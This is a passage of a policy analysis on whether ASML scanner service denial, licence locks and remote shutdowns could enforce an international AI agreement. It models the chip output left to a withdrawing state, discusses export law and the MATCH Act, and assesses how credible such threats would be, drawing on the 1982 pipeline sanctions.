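| 1.5 million, Huawei's estimated 2026 output | 4 | 9 | 3% | 68 | 16 |
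| 5 million | 13 | 31 | 10% | 44 | 10 |
| 14.4 million, all of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 | 36 | 90 | 30% | 23 | 5 |
| 46 million, roughly Nvidia's 2026 output in computing power | 115 | 288 | 96% | Under 1 | Under 1 |

The third row uses Patel and colleagues' estimate that SMIC's advanced lines can process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. The last row uses Epoch AI's estimates that Nvidia will ship the equivalent of 23 million of its older H100 chips in 2026 and that an Ascend 950 has about half an H100's performance. To reach that goal, the state would also need more than three times SMIC's advanced capacity in every other kind of machine, so scanners would not be the main obstacle.

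A programme of 5 million chips a year would more than triple Huawei's output, yet even with a 5% monthly loss of scanners, it could get all the scanner time it needed for more than three and a half years. The rest of the chip industry would suffer much sooner. After one year, 162 scanners would remain, and if the AI programme kept 31, only 131 would be left for phones, cars and ordinary memory, down from 269. Service denial would therefore work mainly as punishment. It would deny the state the AI chips it needed only if h were close to 20%, or if the state needed chips on Nvidia's scale.

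China could give AI chips priority over some products more easily than others. Patel and colleagues point out that Huawei could make fewer of its own phone processors because other Chinese phone makers have theirs made at TSMC. That supply would probably end after a withdrawal, so the government would have to accept a shortage of phones.

The programme might not be able to use the whole fleet, however. Scanners in flash-memory or car-chip fabs sit among machines set up for other processes, and moving them takes time and risks damage. If the programme could use only 100 of the 300 scanners, it would run short after 23 months at a 5% loss and after five months at 20%.

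Less favourable assumptions about manufacturing have a smaller effect. With 100 exposures per wafer and a 20% yield, the programme would need 50 scanners instead of 31. A fleet of 300 scanners losing 5% a month could still supply it for almost three years.

China may run short of advanced memory well before it runs short of scanner time. Patel and colleagues expected China to make about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's older Ascend 910C chips. HBM is the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's logic. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips is higher because half of those chips use slower memory and many of the others use imported HBM. Disabling scanners in memory fabs might therefore limit AI chip output more than disabling the same number in logic fabs, particularly while China was still trying to expand its HBM production.

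### With and without a licence lock

A licence lock, if it held, would reduce chip output in the first year much more than service denial would. The comparison below assumes 90-day licences with staggered expiry dates, service denial in every case, and no wear on idle scanners. In the middle case, the state's engineers bypass the lock on the whole fleet after six months, the short end of the range estimated earlier for tamper-resistant hardware.

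The table uses a monthly loss of 40% for EUV scanners, which leaves about a fifth of them after three months. The 40% is a judgement based on how quickly their light-source parts wear out. War on the Rocks notes that small deviations also reduce an EUV machine's yield. Some scanners would therefore stop making useful chips before they stopped running.

Each cell gives first-year output as a share of normal, followed by total output in months of the full fleet.

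| Case | Immersion, h = 5% | Immersion, h = 20% | EUV, h = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service denial alone | 77%; 20 months | 39%; 5 months | 21%; 2.5 months |
| Lock bypassed after six months | 53%; 20 months | 34%; 5 months | 20%; 2.5 months |
| Lock never bypassed | 12%; 1.5 months | 11%; 1.3 months | 10%; 1.2 months |

In the middle case, an immersion fleet with a 5% loss produces about 1.5 months' worth of output during the first three months, as the licences expire. It then produces nothing until the end of the sixth month, when the 93% of scanners that haven't failed start up again. They produce another 4.9 months' worth by the end of the year.

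A lock that the state eventually bypasses delays production but does not reduce total output, because the scanners have the same working life left when they restart. The delay could be valuable if the other parties used the six months to negotiate or to build up their own computing power. But if the engineers needed only two months, as they might with a lock in ordinary software, first-year output would be 73%, only slightly below the 77% under service denial alone.

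If the state never bypassed the lock, it would get almost no chips from wafers started after it left, because each wafer has to return to the scanners dozens of times. Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip. If a logic wafer spends three months in the fab, the wafers in production on the day the state leaves would be half finished on average, and the scanner time left under 90-day licences would be only about enough to complete them. If SMIC's advanced lines were full of AI wafers that day, the state would get about 3.5 million more AI chips. That is about a quarter of the lines' normal yearly output, double the 12% figure, because the fabs would have done much of the printing before the state left. If the lines were full of phone chips, the state would get very few AI chips, apart from any wafers the fabs managed to rush through. Inspectors would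 therefore need to know what the fabs had in production before a withdrawal.

Estimating the remaining output would also require knowing how many dies and how much memory a state had in storage. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, and this stock supported much of its production in 2024 and 2025. A state with a similar stockpile of dies and memory could keep assembling AI chips after every scanner had stopped.

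### What an EUV fleet would leave behind

EUV scanners would stop sooner, but they make much better chips. Dylan Patel estimates that an EUV scanner prints about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, and that a gigawatt of Rubin chips, including the memory, takes about 2 million EUV passes. Making a gigawatt of these chips a year would therefore take about 3.5 scanners.

A state with 100 EUV scanners, roughly a third of the world's total, could print 29 gigawatts' worth of chips in a normal year if it used them all for AI. Under service denial alone, the scanners would print about six gigawatts' worth before they failed. With a lock that was never bypassed, they would print nearly three. These figures count only scanner time after the state leaves the agreement. The totals could be lower, because the fabs would never finish some of the wafers they started late, or higher, because other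 wafers would already be partly printed when the state left. Even three gigawatts of Rubin chips might be enough for a breakout.

The licence lock adds little for EUV unless it holds permanently, because most scanners would run out of parts soon after engineers bypassed it. Stocks of droplet generators and collector mirrors matter much more, and inspectors could count them. A state that lost its EUV scanners could use immersion machines with multi-patterning instead, though a fab would need time to set up the older process again.

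### The unknown that matters most

For the scanners China has today, which are not publicly known to contain a licence lock, the monthly loss rate has the largest effect on remaining output. Raising it from 5% to 20% cuts total output by three quarters and shortens how long China could sustain a programme of 5 million AI chips a year from 44 months to 10. ASML must have a good idea of how often its scanners have faults that local engineers can't fix, and the parties to an agreement could ask for that data before relying on service denial.

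If an agreement added a licence lock, the time needed to bypass it would matter more. At a 5% monthly loss, first-year output would be 73% of normal if the state's engineers bypassed the lock in two months, and 12% if they never did.

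## Who could order a shutdown

The estimates of remaining output assume that ASML stops helping on the day the state leaves the agreement. But ASML is a private company with contracts to keep its customers' scanners running, so it would want a legal reason to stop. Export law already lets several governments forbid ASML to service a scanner, but no government has an equally clear power to make ASML switch one off.

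### Withholding help and disabling a machine

An export control prohibits companies from supplying listed goods, software and services to certain customers without a licence, which the government can refuse. If ASML is barred from sending a spare part, the scanner that needs it will eventually stop, even though ASML has done nothing to the machine.

A remote shutdown disables a machine that belongs to someone else. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to seriously interrupt an information system, intentionally and without right, by sending or deleting data. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers anyone who sends a command that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. A scanner's control system would very probably fall under both laws. An ASML engineer who sent a stop command to a Chinese fab would therefore need a legal right to do so, which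 a phone call from a minister would not provide.

A customer could sign a contract that gives ASML the right to stop the scanner under stated conditions. A parliament could also create that right in a law that puts the AI agreement into effect. An intelligence service might stop the scanner under its own powers, but that would be a covert cyber operation, much like the sabotage that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty allows as a "Protective Action".

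Whether a shutdown would be legal also depends on the wording of the agreement. Under international law, a state injured by a breach of a treaty may respond with countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal, provided they are proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Leaving with proper notice is not a breach, so the agreement would need to impose a duty that a departing state could breach, such as the draft treaty's requirement to dismantle scanners during the notice period. Even then, letting a licence lapse would be easier to defend than erasing calibration data, because ASML could issue a new licence if the state came back.

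A licence lock would remove much of the legal difficulty, because the customer would have accepted it in advance and ASML could stop the scanner by not sending a renewal file. If that file counted as controlled software, a government could block it by refusing an export licence, as it can with a spare part. A secret lock would not have the legal protection of the customer's consent. Polish prosecutors and the antitrust authority took up the case of Newag's trains, whose owners had never agreed to the locks.

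### ASML's contracts

ASML is contractually obliged to service machines in China, as Reiners (2026) points out in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. Most legal systems excuse a company from a contract that the law forbids it to perform, so a government ban would give ASML a defence against its customers' claims. ASML would have no such defence if it stopped servicing them on its own judgement that China had left an AI agreement.

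ASML would also be giving up a great deal of money, since China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A company in that position would want a written order before acting.

### The Dutch government and the EU

The Netherlands has the most direct power over ASML, whose headquarters and main factory are there. It began restricting exports of some immersion scanners in 2023. Its licences also cover some servicing and spare parts, so a reported plan in August 2024 to let them lapse caused concern. An end date on a licence makes it easier for a government under pressure to cut off service, because it only has to let the licence expire.

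Dutch controls can also cover software. The EU's regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, treats sending controlled software electronically outside the EU as an export. The Dutch government could therefore require a licence for an update that ASML sent over its remote-access system, as it could for a shipment of lenses.

These powers are weaker once goods have left the Netherlands. A Chinese engineer who fits a part from a warehouse in Shanghai is not exporting anything from the Netherlands. The Dutch government could order ASML to stop supporting that engineer, but it could not stop a fab from then hiring the engineer.

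The Netherlands has shown that it can command a company as well as restrict one. In the autumn of 2025 it used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order after about seven weeks. But that law is meant to keep goods available in an emergency, so it would be an odd basis for disabling machines abroad.

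EU member states, not the European Commission, issue export licences, under common rules that let them add national controls for reasons of public security. The EU could ban servicing through sanctions, as it has for much equipment in Russia, but all 27 governments would have to agree. One government friendly to the withdrawing state could therefore block EU sanctions, but not a Dutch national control.

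### American and Japanese powers

The United States can control a machine built in the Netherlands through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods made with US technology. It can also control the parts that ASML buys or makes in America, including light sources from Cymer. It has less control over people. The 2022 ban on servicing advanced Chinese fabs applied only to ASML's American employees.

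Japan would have to act too, or a withdrawing state could turn to Nikon, Canon and the laser maker Gigaphoton. Japan tightened its export controls in 2023 and can refuse licences to all three companies.

### What the MATCH Act would do

The MATCH Act would combine these separate powers into a single policy of denying service to Chinese fabs. Michael Baumgartner introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and a Senate version followed on 13 April.

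The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) defines servicing to include remote work and firmware updates as well as engineers' visits. Its restrictions would apply to all immersion scanners in China, regardless of accuracy. The bill exempts existing fabs that foreign companies own and operate, such as Samsung's memory factory in Xi'an. If China seized such a fab, the exemption would end, but the scanners would have been serviced recently and ASML's parts might still be on site.

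The bill would give American officials 60 days to list the equipment and fabs, and they would meanwhile press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt matching controls. Any ally that had not done so after 150 days would face American controls on its companies' equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains that the Commerce Department would expand the Foreign Direct Product Rule to any foreign tool containing American software, technology or components. Any amount of American content would count, so the rule would cover practically every advanced scanner.

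The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is similar but puts more weight on persuasion. It calls a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" the best route. Before imposing controls, officials would have to certify for each ally that diplomacy had failed.

Baumgartner then offered a softer text for the House committee's meeting on 22 April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The main differences are these:

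| | Introduced House and Senate bills | Substitute House text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Latest deadline | 240 days | 300 days |
| Licences to export equipment | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Licences to service equipment | Policy of denial | Licence required, but no stated policy of denial |

The substitute also calls for officials to consider whether deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers should have their own controls. Such controls could close the gap that would let Cymer and Gigaphoton keep supplying lasers for scanners that ASML is not allowed to service. The substitute suggests controlling servicing through General Prohibition 10, an existing American rule that forbids people to service an item if they know that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it.

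These texts would deny service to scanners, but none of them requires anyone to shut one down. The broad definition of servicing might also hinder a shutdown. Sending new firmware to a Chinese fab would need a licence, even if the firmware was meant to disable the machine, so a government that wanted ASML to send a stop command would first have to permit contact that the act was meant to end.

The deadlines are also far too long for a response to a breakout. If officials began the process only when a state left an AI agreement, its fabs could receive service for another 150 to 300 days. Many older immersion lasers are serviced more often than every 300 days, so a fab could have every laser serviced once more and keep buying spares. An agreement would need controls already in place, ready to take effect on the day a state withdraws.

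The softer text, which requires a licence but sets no policy of denial, would be better for deterring China from leaving an AI agreement. Officials could approve servicing for Chinese fabs while China complied and refuse it if China left. Under a policy of denial, they would have to refuse service whether or not China complied. The House bill as introduced lets officials lift the controls on an ally's goods once the ally adopts its own, but has no provision for lifting them because China has joined a treaty. In every version that sets an end date, the act expires after five years, so a longer agreement would need a new law.

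### The act's progress and the allies' objections

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the act on 22 April. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that China cannot make advanced chips without these machines and parts, and probably won't be able to for years (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). In June, Baumgartner offered much the same text as the substitute for inclusion in the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). By July the act was due to go into a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. The Trump administration had not yet taken a public position.

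Reiners writes that the act still looked unlikely to pass until November, when reports of Nvidia chips smuggled into China strengthened the case for tighter controls. But on 8 December it was in doubt again. According to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the act was too broad and might slip to 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, though he still expected enough support for restricting technology exports to China. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that Senator Banks wanted Congress to pass the export-control measures in the defence bill without delay, including legislation from Pete Ricketts, who introduced the MATCH Act in the Senate.

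The Dutch government opposes the act mainly because it would let Washington decide what a Dutch company may export. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc. The government also thinks the act goes too far and would hurt European industry (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned to lobby against it in Washington on 9 and 10 December. ASML also objects, partly because it expects a ban to speed up its Chinese rivals' progress.

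At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own industrial interest, because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, told reporters afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also defended the EU's own controls as effective, with "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026).

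These objections are about who decides, and they do not rule out a European decision to deny service. But Reiners argues that European governments do not share the US government's interest in holding back China's AI sector. An AI agreement might narrow that difference, because European governments that had joined it would be enforcing their own treaty against a state that had left. Their legal and political position would be much stronger than if they were following an American statute.

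Even if the act passed, the White House would have discretion over how strictly to apply it. Reiners expects that President Trump's wish for good relations with China could lead the administration not to enforce the act's toughest provisions. A president could use the same discretion to help preserve an AI agreement or to overlook a breach of it.

### China's penalties for obeying foreign sanctions

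China can also put pressure on ASML, because decrees issued in 2026 allow it to penalise firms that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. ASML therefore risks pressure from both the United States and China, as IO+ reported in October, citing the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. It could face American penalties if it serviced a Chinese scanner against an American ban, and Chinese penalties if it refused.

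ASML has staff, customers and spare parts in China, so it would have trouble avoiding a Chinese penalty. A Chinese court might not accept a Dutch or American ban as an excuse for breaking contracts, even if a Dutch court did. China could also retaliate against the Netherlands. Reiners thinks China would probably punish the country to discourage others from siding with the United States, and notes that European companies suffered in 2025 when China restricted rare earth exports in a dispute with the United States.

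If China joined an AI agreement, the other parties should ask it to exempt treaty enforcement from the decrees and to let its fabs sign contracts that permit a suspension of service. China could repeal the exemption when it left, but repealing it beforehand would give the other parties some warning. The exemption would also protect ASML while China was still a member, for example if inspectors wanted ASML to stop servicing one fab that had exceeded its quota.

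### Who would act against each state

The legal powers are strongest against China, because the Netherlands, the United States and Japan have restricted its access to chipmaking equipment for years. But the draft treaty's first governing council would have only two members, the United States and China, and neither licenses ASML's exports from the Netherlands. The council could find that China had left the agreement, but the Dutch government would have to refuse the licences, unless the United States used its own controls to stop the exports.

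A Dutch refusal to license EUV parts would take effect against Taiwan or South Korea within months. The political obstacle would come from the United States, because TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips that American companies design. By helping to stop TSMC's scanners, Washington would cut off much of its own supply. It would also be acting against a partner it wants to protect from China or, in South Korea's case, a treaty ally.

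The Netherlands could not normally use export licences to keep parts from a fab in another EU country, because most dual-use goods move freely inside the EU. To withhold parts for Intel's EUV scanners in Ireland, for example, it would need a measure at EU level or a new Dutch law.

The United States would be the hardest state to act against. No president would apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule, an American rule, to American fabs to enforce a treaty the United States had just left. The Dutch government could forbid ASML to send parts and updates from Veldhoven, and Japan could do the same with Nikon. But the Defense Production Act lets the president require American companies, including Cymer, to put government orders first. Washington could also stop Cymer's exports, which would leave ASML unable to finish EUV scanners for anyone else. A Dutch ban might still hurt American fabs by cutting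 off their access to new Zeiss optics and ASML's Dutch specialists.

An arrangement that could disable Chinese scanners but not American ones would look to China like another export control, and the United States would have to offer something in return.

### A vendor, one government or several parties

ASML could hold the authority itself. It has the machines' data and the engineers, and it would hold the signing key for a licence lock, so it could act fastest. But it would have to judge whether a state had broken a treaty while that state's fabs were among its best customers. The state could also pressure ASML's staff inside its borders. The Dutch and American governments could pressure ASML too, so in practice they would soon control the decision.

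A single government would have more legitimacy than a company, and it could compel ASML to act. The Netherlands is the natural choice because it has jurisdiction over ASML, but a country of 18 million people would have to withstand retaliation from whichever power it acted against. The United States could withstand retaliation more easily, but China would be unlikely to let its main rival control a lock on its scanners. American control would also be no remedy if the United States left the agreement.

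Several parties could share the authority by splitting the signing key. In a threshold signature scheme, n parties each hold a share of the key, and any k of them together can produce a valid signature. If a scanner needs a signed licence to keep running, then:

refusals needed to stop a scanner = n − k + 1

Suppose that the United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan and an international agency each hold a share, and that a renewal needs three of the five. Three refusals would stop a scanner. If China left the agreement, it could approve its own renewals but would need two other parties to agree. No single party could stop another's fabs, two parties could be offline without interrupting renewals, and a thief would have to steal three shares instead of one key.

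If renewals needed all five approvals, any one party could stop every scanner in the world by withholding its own. If they needed only two, a withdrawing state with one ally could keep its fabs running. No value of k works well with only two parties, as on the draft treaty's first council. If k were one, each state could renew its own licences forever, and if k were two, each could shut down the other's scanners at will.

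The membership matters as much as the number. In the five-party example, the United States would have two allies, the Netherlands and Japan, among the other four holders. If both stayed loyal, it could leave the agreement and keep its scanners licensed. The parties could reduce this advantage by barring a state from voting on its own scanners. Three of the remaining four holders would then have to approve, so China and the agency could stop American scanners by refusing, even if the Netherlands and Japan objected. But the Netherlands and Japan could stop Chinese scanners in the same way. China would probably want more neutral members before it accepted either rule.

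The scheme would have to prevent ASML from bypassing it. If ASML could still send a software update that removed the licence check, a government could order the company to unlock scanners at home or in an allied country. The parties would therefore need to split the key for signing firmware as well, or at least inspect each update before ASML released it. That would slow routine improvements and let rival governments closely examine ASML's software.

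Splitting a key also doesn't affect the supply of parts and engineers, which only the supplier countries can cut off. The agreement could require the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and the United States to refuse service licences automatically once a set majority found that a state had left. Each country would need to pass the necessary law in advance. Otherwise, its government would have to find a legal basis for refusal, and the political will to act, while the withdrawing state was already making chips.

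## Whether the threat would be believed

The legal power to disable scanners will deter a state only if its leaders expect other governments to use it, expect it to work, and expect the damage to outweigh what they would gain by leaving the agreement. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, a Cold War text on deterrence, explains why the first expectation is hard to create. A country's threat to defend its own territory is easy to believe. Its threat to act elsewhere at its own expense is less believable, because it might prefer to back down when the time comes. A threat to disable scanners is of this second kind, since the countries that ordered it would lose sales, chips and good relations with a major power.

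### Expected delay

A simple formula combines the main uncertainties:

expected delay = p × q × D

p is the chance that governments give the order, q is the chance that the disablement works, and D is how long it delays the breakout if it works. Deterrence depends on what the state's leaders believe these values are.

The table compares a state that leaves the agreement while its fabs still depend on ASML with one that first spends a year preparing. The numbers are illustrative.

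| Case | p | q | D | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 60% | 70% | 10 months | 4.2 months |
| A year of preparation | 60% | 40% | 3 months | 0.7 months |

During that year, the state disconnects its scanners, which lowers q because a stop command can no longer reach them. It also stockpiles parts and trains engineers, which lowers D because the fabs can do more of their own repairs. The order is as likely as before, but the expected delay falls by more than 80%.

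Suppose that leaving would give a state a six-month lead because its rival needs that long to restart its own AI programme. If the state had not prepared for disablement, the expected delay would cancel that lead only if its leaders thought the order to disable the machines was at least 86% likely to come. If it had prepared, the expected delay would be just 1.2 months even if they were certain of the order. Firmer promises to act would therefore do little to deter a prepared state. The parties would gain more by making preparation difficult, for example by limiting stocks of spare parts.

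The damage to the state's other chip production would be another reason not to leave. Leaders may also care about more than the average delay. In the first case, they face a 42% chance of a ten-month delay and a 58% chance of no delay. Leaders who thought they were losing the AI race anyway might accept those odds, while leaders fairly content with the agreement probably wouldn't.

### Why the order might never come

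Farrell and Newman (2019) use the term "weaponised interdependence" to describe how governments exploit companies and institutions at the centre of global networks. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the aim as a bargaining advantage over others in the network. One method is the chokepoint effect, in which a government cuts an opponent off from a hub that the opponent can't easily replace. The government needs jurisdiction over the hub, as well as domestic institutions that let it act. If several governments share control of the hub, they may have to act together.

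Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. It is based near Brussels, but the EU could use it against other countries only when all member states agreed on sanctions. ASML is at least as central to lithography as SWIFT is to banking, and control over its machines and their parts is also divided. If denying service requires the Netherlands, the United States and Japan to act, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all three act is about 51%.

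The Dutch government would have to consider ASML's losses. Estimates of the cost of a ban on servicing machines in China usually count $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue, but IO+ reports that up to $9 billion in total sales could be at risk. Tom's Hardware points out that blocked orders could also leave ASML with idle capacity and machines it can't easily sell elsewhere. A state planning to leave could increase these losses by placing large orders shortly beforehand. The other parties could reduce the pressure on the Dutch by agreeing in advance to share ASML's losses.

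The need for ordinary chips would also discourage governments from acting. Frans-Paul van der Putten of the Clingendael Institute told IO+ in 2024 that the machines ASML was selling to China were for mass-producing regular chips, only some of which have military uses. He thought ending those sales altogether would greatly escalate the pressure on China. Disabling machines already in use would be more drastic, and would also hurt foreign manufacturers that buy the chips. The Dutch government suspended its Nexperia order when carmakers ran short of that one company's chips.

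A licence lock would let the parties stop only the scanners in fabs that make AI chips. Governments would be more willing to order that than a full shutdown, so the threat would be more believable. But the shutdown would do less damage, because a state that left the agreement could move some AI production to the fabs that were still running.

China could retaliate faster than service denial could take effect. IO+ reports that Beijing would probably respond to the MATCH Act by restricting exports of critical raw materials to the United States and Europe. Factories that depend on rare earths might run short within weeks, while an immersion scanner with spare laser parts could keep printing for a year or more. Once a state had left the agreement, the other parties would be trying to make it return, which Schelling calls "compellence" to distinguish it from deterrence. They would have to keep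 up the pressure, and endure the harm to their own economies, until the state gave in. Its leaders might leave even if they expected the other governments to order a denial of service, because they also expected those governments to withdraw the order.

Recent American policy gives Chinese leaders some reason to doubt the threat. Washington let Nvidia keep selling advanced chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds, as IO+ notes. A Chinese leader could reasonably conclude that other chip controls were also negotiable.

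### The pipeline sanctions of 1982

The United States tried to use a technological chokepoint in 1982, and its allies defeated it. Poland's Communist government had declared martial law in December 1981 to suppress the trade union Solidarity. President Ronald Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible and banned American sales of equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reported that the European companies supplying the compressors all relied on General Electric's patents for a crucial component. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American licences.

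*Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019) describes how European companies at first began to comply with the ban. At the end of July, the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told parliament that it was wrong for one very powerful nation to stop companies from fulfilling existing contracts. Other European leaders followed, and governments formally ordered their companies to ignore the ban. France threatened to requisition Dresser-France's facilities and complete the company's order. The US government punished the companies that delivered, but this also hurt American firms, and members of Congress began looking for ways to reverse the policy.

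Reagan lifted the ban on 13 November. In a letter to Thatcher the day before, he called a new allied agreement on trade with the East a victory that would stop the Soviet Union from exploiting divisions among the allies (Reagan, 1982). France then dissociated itself from the agreement, according to *France remains apart from gasline accord* (The Press, 1982).

The Reagan administration had estimated that the ban would delay the pipeline by up to two years. Edward Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told a Senate subcommittee in July 1982 that the ban was unlikely to cause significant delays. The pipeline opened in 1984, as the Soviet Union had planned.

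The extended ban lasted about five months. If the allies denied service to a fleet of 300 immersion scanners for that long, and 5% of the working machines failed each month, 232 would still be running when the allies gave in. ASML could then repair many of the others. D therefore depends on both how long the allies keep denying service and how quickly scanners fail.

Nephew blames the failure partly on Washington's refusal to accept economic losses of its own. Reagan asked Europeans to give up their contracts but wouldn't restore an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union. The year before, Japan had agreed to his request that Komatsu not complete a sale of pipelaying machines to the Soviet Union. Ten days later, the US Commerce Department licensed Komatsu's American competitor, Caterpillar, to sell the Soviets the same kind of machine. The Dutch could make a similar complaint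 if the United States asked ASML to give up its Chinese business while Nvidia kept selling chips to China.

ChinaTalk also compares the MATCH Act with the pipeline dispute but expects the allies to react less strongly. The United States has been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan for years, so new controls would be less of a surprise. European leaders considered the pipeline important to their energy security, whereas the act mainly threatens commercial interests. ChinaTalk adds that the allies stayed with the United States even after it threatened to annex Greenland.

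An AI agreement could improve the odds further if the supplier countries had signed it. If a state announced its withdrawal, nobody could dispute that it had left. A state that stayed in while secretly exceeding its chip quota would be much harder to act against. The allies might spend months arguing about the evidence, as they did in 1982, when the Europeans doubted that Moscow had ordered the crackdown in Poland.

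### The risks of acting early

A remote shutdown would probably work only once against any state. After the first use, its fabs would disconnect every scanner they could restart, and fabs in other countries might disconnect theirs as a precaution. The parties also couldn't prove beforehand that the shutdown worked without showing the state's engineers what they would have to defeat. A licence lock would be easier to demonstrate, because inspectors could let one scanner's licence expire, confirm that the scanner stopped, and then renew the licence. ASML could also halt and resume deliveries of parts repeatedly, though each interruption would give local engineers more practice at working without them.

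Because a state can disconnect its scanners so quickly, the other parties might be tempted to shut them down at the first sign of trouble. If they were wrong, they would punish a state that was still complying with the agreement. Schelling argues that every threat needs a matching assurance, because a warning not to take another step deters only if the person who stops is safe. A state that expects an attack whatever it does has more reason to do what is forbidden, and to do it sooner. A government that expected to lose ASML's support anyway would want to leave while its lasers were freshly serviced and its stores of parts were full.

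Each side's fear could also increase the other's. The state might disconnect its scanners because it feared a shutdown, and the other parties might then see the disconnection as preparation for leaving. Schelling (1980) calls this kind of problem "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Relying on a licence lock instead of a remote stop command would reduce the danger, because the state would have less to gain by disconnecting first.

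### Disconnection as a warning sign

Farrell and Newman also describe a "panopticon effect", in which a government gathers information from traffic passing through a hub. ASML's remote connections could serve a similar purpose, because a sudden silence from a country's scanners might be a sign that it was preparing to leave. How strong a sign depends on how often loyal states disconnect theirs:

chance that the state plans to leave = a × b / (a × b + (1 − a) × c)

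Suppose that, before anyone notices a disconnection, there is a 5% chance that a state is planning to leave. Suppose also that a state planning to leave would have an 80% chance of disconnecting, and a loyal state a 10% chance. After a disconnection, the chance that the state is planning to leave rises to about 30%. That is high enough to justify an urgent inspection, but if the other parties disabled the scanners after every disconnection, they would punish a loyal state in about seven cases out of ten.

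The agreement could make the signal clearer by requiring fabs to keep their scanners connected and to announce any planned interruption. If that cut c to 1%, the same disconnection would imply an 81% chance that the state planned to leave. Fabs would still have some innocent reasons to disconnect without notice, such as a newly discovered weakness in internet cryptography like those announced in December 2026. A state planning to leave could use such a discovery as an excuse. It could also disconnect one fab at a time, so that no single step looked alarming.

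A fab can disconnect its scanners in minutes, so the state could wait until the day it left, and the disconnection might come too late to be a useful warning. The state would have a reason to disconnect them sooner only if it feared an early shutdown. Stockpiling parts and training staff take much longer, so unusual orders for laser parts or a campaign to hire ASML's local engineers might give months of warning. But commercial fabs worried about export controls would do the same things.

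If inspectors found several of these signs together, the parties could shorten new licences from 90 days to 30, so that the scanners would stop sooner after a withdrawal. A state that stayed in the agreement would keep making chips, and the parties could restore the 90-day licences once inspectors were satisfied.

### Taking the decision out of the crisis

Governments can make a threat more believable by giving up the chance to change their minds. Schelling compares this to burning a bridge behind one's own army. An enemy who sees that the army can't retreat has to expect it to fight. Similarly, a Norwegian directive of 1949 required officers by law to mobilise if the country was attacked, whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop as false.

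An expiring licence would apply the same principle to scanners. After a withdrawal, the scanners would stop unless governments agreed to renew the licence, so indecision would lead to a shutdown. Suppose that three governments share control, and that each has a 50% chance of voting to stop the scanners, a 20% chance of voting to keep them running and a 30% chance of failing to decide in time. The chance that the scanners stop is 50% if a shutdown needs two votes, but about 90% if a renewal needs two votes.

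This would help even against a state that had prepared. Suppose its engineers need 18 months to defeat a lock in tamper-resistant hardware, and they start a year before the state leaves the agreement. With 90-day licences and staggered renewal dates, the state would still lose about 4.5 months of output after withdrawal. If p is 90% and q is 70%, the expected delay is 2.8 months. That is about four times as long as in the earlier case of a prepared state, but less than half of a six-month lead.

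Even if licences expire automatically, the governments might respond to a threat of retaliation by voting for one more renewal to allow time for talks, and then for another. The agreement would need to specify when renewals must end, for instance if a state gives notice and then misses a deadline for dismantling its equipment. Vague terms would also invite what Schelling calls "salami tactics", in which an opponent breaks a rule in steps too small to provoke a response. A state might exceed its chip quota by 2%, then 5%, then 10%, and never formally leave. Licences that covered a fixed number of exposures would help, because nobody would have to judge whether the excess was serious. But Schelling also warns that automatic commitments can be dangerous, and a mistake or technical failure could stop fabs in states that had broken no rules.

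Service denial can't expire in quite the same way, but legislation can make it harder for a president to bargain away. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act would do this. American negotiators could tell China that the decision belonged to Congress, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he finds it useful to "refer things to the Hill". The precedent is the Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, which denied the Soviet Union normal trading terms while the White House was pursuing better relations. Loose enforcement could still weaken the effect.

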